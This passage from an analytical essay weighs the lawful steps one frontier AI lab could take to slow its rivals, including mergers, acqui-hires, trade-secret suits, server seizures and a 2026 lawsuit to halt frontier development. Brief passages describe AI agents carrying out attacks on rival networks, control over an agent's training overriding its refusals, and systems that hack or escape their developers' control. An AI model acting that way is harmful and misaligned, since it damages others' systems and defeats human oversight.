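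Legal checks would have more time to take effect if the group wanted to hold rivals back for years. The group would need to pay staff, buy chips and keep customers after suspicion fell on the company, and the trust or the foundation could install directors who would dismiss the people responsible. OpenAI's history suggests that such dismissals might be reversed. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. But the board had accused Altman only of lacking candour, and employees might be slower to defend a chief executive whose orders could send them to prison.

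AI agents make the objection stronger, because a chief executive who once needed a dozen engineers for an attack might soon need only one or two, so fewer people could refuse or report it. A well-trained agent might also refuse, but the people ordering the attack may also control its training. Outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has promised, might then be among the few people able to notice the attack in time.

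## Which lawful steps can slow a rival?

Besides cutting prices and lobbying, Lab A has several lawful ways to slow Lab B. Buying Lab B would slow it the most, but regulators would probably block the purchase. Most of the other steps would delay Lab B by weeks or months. Many of them work only if Lab B cooperates or has done something wrong, and none of the steps would slow Lab C much.

| Step | How soon it could slow Lab B | Effect on Lab C | How long it would last |
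|---|---|---|---|
| Buying Lab B | A year or more, if regulators allow it | None | Permanently, though staff can leave and start again |
| Hiring its leaders and licensing its technology | Weeks | Little | Until Lab B rebuilds its team |
| Persuading it to step aside | At once, if it agrees | None, unless Lab C agrees too | As long as Lab B is willing |
| Suing over secrets or patents | Months for an injunction, years for a verdict | Little | Until Lab B replaces the disputed technology |
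| Enforcing terms of service | Days | Some, by closing accounts | Until it finds another model |
| Asking a court to seize servers | Days | Only on servers in cooperating countries | Until the operators move |
| Suing to halt frontier development | Months or years, if ever | Almost none | As long as the order stands |

### Buying Lab B

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law from 1914, bars a company from buying another's shares or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The government doesn't have to prove bad intent or wait for prices to rise.

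Regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. Under their 2023 guidelines, the US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points to that total and gives the merged company over 30% of the market. Suppose Lab A has 40% of the market for business AI models and Lab B has 27%, as Menlo Ventures estimated for Anthropic and OpenAI. Their merger would add 2,160 points (67² − 40² − 27²). Lab A would add more than 100 points by buying any lab with more than 1.25% of the market.

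The companies would also have to notify the agencies and wait at least 30 days, and an in-depth review can take a year. Lab A couldn't stop Lab B's training during that wait. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million penalty because the buyers had taken control before the waiting period ended and halted the target's new drilling.

Buying a competitor's product to shelve it is even riskier. Questcor sold an expensive hormone drug, and in 2013 it bought the US rights to a potential competitor, Synacthen. The FTC alleged that Questcor did this to protect its monopoly. Questcor's successor paid $100 million in 2017 and had to license Synacthen to another company.

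Lab A would have a better chance of lawfully buying Lab B if Lab B were about to collapse, because the law allows some purchases of failing companies. But Lab A would have to show that no other available buyer threatened competition less, and a cloud company might well want to buy a frontier lab.

### Taking the staff and leaving the company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a lab that had raised $1.3 billion the year before to build frontier models. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection's new management later said that it had stopped trying to build the next generation of models. This is probably the clearest case of a lawful deal leading a lab to stop competing at the frontier, although nobody has shown that Microsoft wanted that result.

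Such deals can avoid the notification rules if the buyer takes no shares and only a non-exclusive licence, but regulators may still review them. Britain's competition authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. It might not reach the same view of Lab B. US agencies can also challenge a deal years after it closes.

Inflection's founders wanted to leave, but Lab B's leaders may refuse. Lab A can still make offers to individual engineers, though Lab B will make counter-offers. People who leave can also start a new lab, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. California lets a buyer bar owners who sell their shares in a business from competing with it, but it generally voids non-compete agreements with ordinary employees.

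### Stepping aside for a safer project

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safer project and assist it, under terms to be agreed case by case. A typical trigger under the charter might be a better than even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI's promise to step aside may no longer stand. Sam Altman published new principles for the company in April 2026 (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026), and they omit the promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. However, OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025 that its public benefit corporation would publish the charter (California Department of Justice, 2025). A duty to publish principles may not include a duty to act on them, and a rival lab probably couldn't enforce either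 one.

Antitrust law would not prevent Lab B from giving up frontier work on its own, but it could prohibit a deal with Lab A to do so. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), two companies had competed to sell courses for the Georgia bar exam. One agreed to leave the state and license its materials and brand to the other in return for a share of the revenue. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face.

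That company had stopped competing with its rival and started assisting it, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter. OpenAI could distinguish its promise by pointing to its safety purpose and by taking no payment, but a court would give the purpose little weight after *Professional Engineers*. Lab B would be safer leaving on its own and publishing its safety research for everyone. That would end one frontier project immediately, but Lab A can't force Lab B to do it.

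### Suing over secrets and patents

Waymo's case against Uber is the best precedent for slowing an AI project with a trade-secret suit. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused a former engineer of downloading about 14,000 files before he left to work on Uber's cars. Within three months a judge had ordered Uber to return the files and keep the engineer away from its work on laser sensors, but did not stop the whole programme. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

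xAI has had much less success against OpenAI. It sued in September 2025 over departing staff. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint, writing that it "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and pointed instead to eight employees who had left at around the same time (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). She then refused xAI a six-month pause to look for more evidence, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

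xAI's next version focused on a presentation that one engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that too, in June, because employers routinely ask candidates about past work. A different rule, she wrote, could expose them to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

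xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 13 July (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). OpenAI asked Lin the same day to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal costs. She can do so only if she finds that xAI sued in bad faith, which The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* calls a much higher bar than losing twice. OpenAI argues that xAI wanted to discourage staff from joining a rival, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). If Lab A's directors wrote that they were suing to slow Lab B down, they would be handing Lab B the same argument.

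Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed three days before xAI's appeal, alleges the kind of conduct that xAI couldn't show. According to The Next Web, Apple claims that OpenAI's hardware chief told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to their job interviews.

Even with good evidence of theft, a plaintiff has to connect the stolen material to the rival's model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls proof of use one of the hardest questions in such cases. If Lab B learned from a stolen document which training method to avoid, the finished model might show no trace of the document. A win at trial may also be overturned on appeal. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out a $40 million trade-secret verdict and ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly told jurors that the defendant had to prove part of the case (Law360's *9th Circ. Erases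 Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*).

Patents look even less useful. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent owner who wins doesn't automatically get an injunction. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected patents that merely applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data. US trade officials can block imports that infringe a patent. But the same court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that this power covers physical goods, not files sent over the internet, so officials couldn't stop Americans from downloading Lab C's weights.

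### Terms that forbid building a competitor

If Lab B breaks the usual contract ban on building competing models, Lab A can close its accounts the same day and sue for breach of contract, though the lawsuit may take years. LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that copied LinkedIn users' public profiles, went to court in 2017. A judge found in late 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

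Some courts may not enforce the terms. In 2024 a federal judge rejected X's attempt to use its terms to stop a company from copying public posts, partly because X was claiming something like copyright in text it didn't own. Lab B could make the same argument about a model's answers, since the labs generally give customers whatever rights exist in them. It could also challenge the ban as a restraint of trade under the California rule applied in *Ixchel*.

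Lab C would hide its distillation. The 24,000 fake accounts in Anthropic's complaint about distillation averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy honest customer could easily match. Better detection does seem to slow a rival, since one source partly attributed Z.AI's delay to it. But it works against a follower that learns from Lab A's model, and has almost no effect on a rival with good methods of its own.

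### Court-ordered seizures

Microsoft takes down botnets, criminals' networks of infected computers, by filing a sealed case against the unnamed operators and showing a judge which servers or web addresses they use. The judge can order a seizure without notifying the operators, because a warning would give them time to move. In 2011 US marshals, accompanied by Microsoft staff, entered hosting centres in several American cities and seized the servers behind Rustock, a botnet that sent billions of spam messages a day.

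Microsoft has used the method in AI as well. In December 2024 it sued people who had used stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its AI services, and a court let it seize a website they relied on.

Lab A has no comparable wrong to show a judge. Botnet operators also rarely come to court to defend themselves, whereas Lab B has a known address and lawyers, so a judge would have little reason to act without hearing from it. Judges have reason to be careful. In 2014 Microsoft seized 22 web domains from No-IP, an honest company whose service some criminals used, and No-IP said millions of its customers' sites went down.

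Lab A could use this tool in two situations. If Lab B's agents were attacking Lab A's network, a judge might order a cloud provider to disconnect the servers they were using. If Lab B had stolen Lab A's weights and seemed likely to hide them, the Defend Trade Secrets Act would let a court, in extraordinary circumstances, seize the copy without first notifying Lab B. Neither order would cover Lab B's own training cluster unless the stolen copy was there, and even then the court would aim to secure the copy, not to end the research.

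### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from building stronger models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices generally (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). They also call the labs' conduct a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the whole community.

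Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

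The nonprofits want a court order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day they sued. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that a second order would bar the labs from using AI systems to autonomously conduct research into stronger models. If a judge granted both orders, five frontier projects would stop at once, which no other step discussed here could achieve.

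That outcome is unlikely. California courts have used nuisance law boldly, but mostly to clean up harm that has already happened. Local governments sued lead-paint makers in 2000, long after shops had stopped selling the paint, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. The claim about hacking is the nonprofits' strongest, because it rests on events like the attack on Hugging Face. A judge who accepted it could order safer testing without halting the technology's development.

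Government plaintiffs have narrower demands and may get further. California's suit against OpenAI, filed three days later, seeks an injunction and penalties and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge hadn't ruled by mid-November, but after Florida's filing OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The Hugging Face attack had also given OpenAI reasons to pause, so it's hard to know how much Florida's motion contributed.

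### Could a competitor bring a case like this?

Lab A could probably start such a case. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. The Supreme Court of California accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Lab A might point to the cost of repelling Lab B's agents. For the nuisance claim, it would also need an injury different in kind from everyone else's, and a break-in at its own network might qualify.

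Winning would be much harder. In *Cel-Tech* the same court held that a company accusing a direct competitor of unfair practices must show a threat to competition similar to an antitrust violation. A complaint that Lab B competes too fast wouldn't meet that test, so Lab A would have to rely on a specific unlawful act by Lab B, such as hacking, and the likely remedy would be an order to stop the hacking. The law wouldn't apply to Lab C's training in China.

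A judge would also ask why an order should cover only Lab B. The nonprofits' complaint relies heavily on the defendants' own words, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Lab A's directors would have to put similar warnings in their complaint, and Lab B could quote those warnings when it asked for the same order against Lab A.
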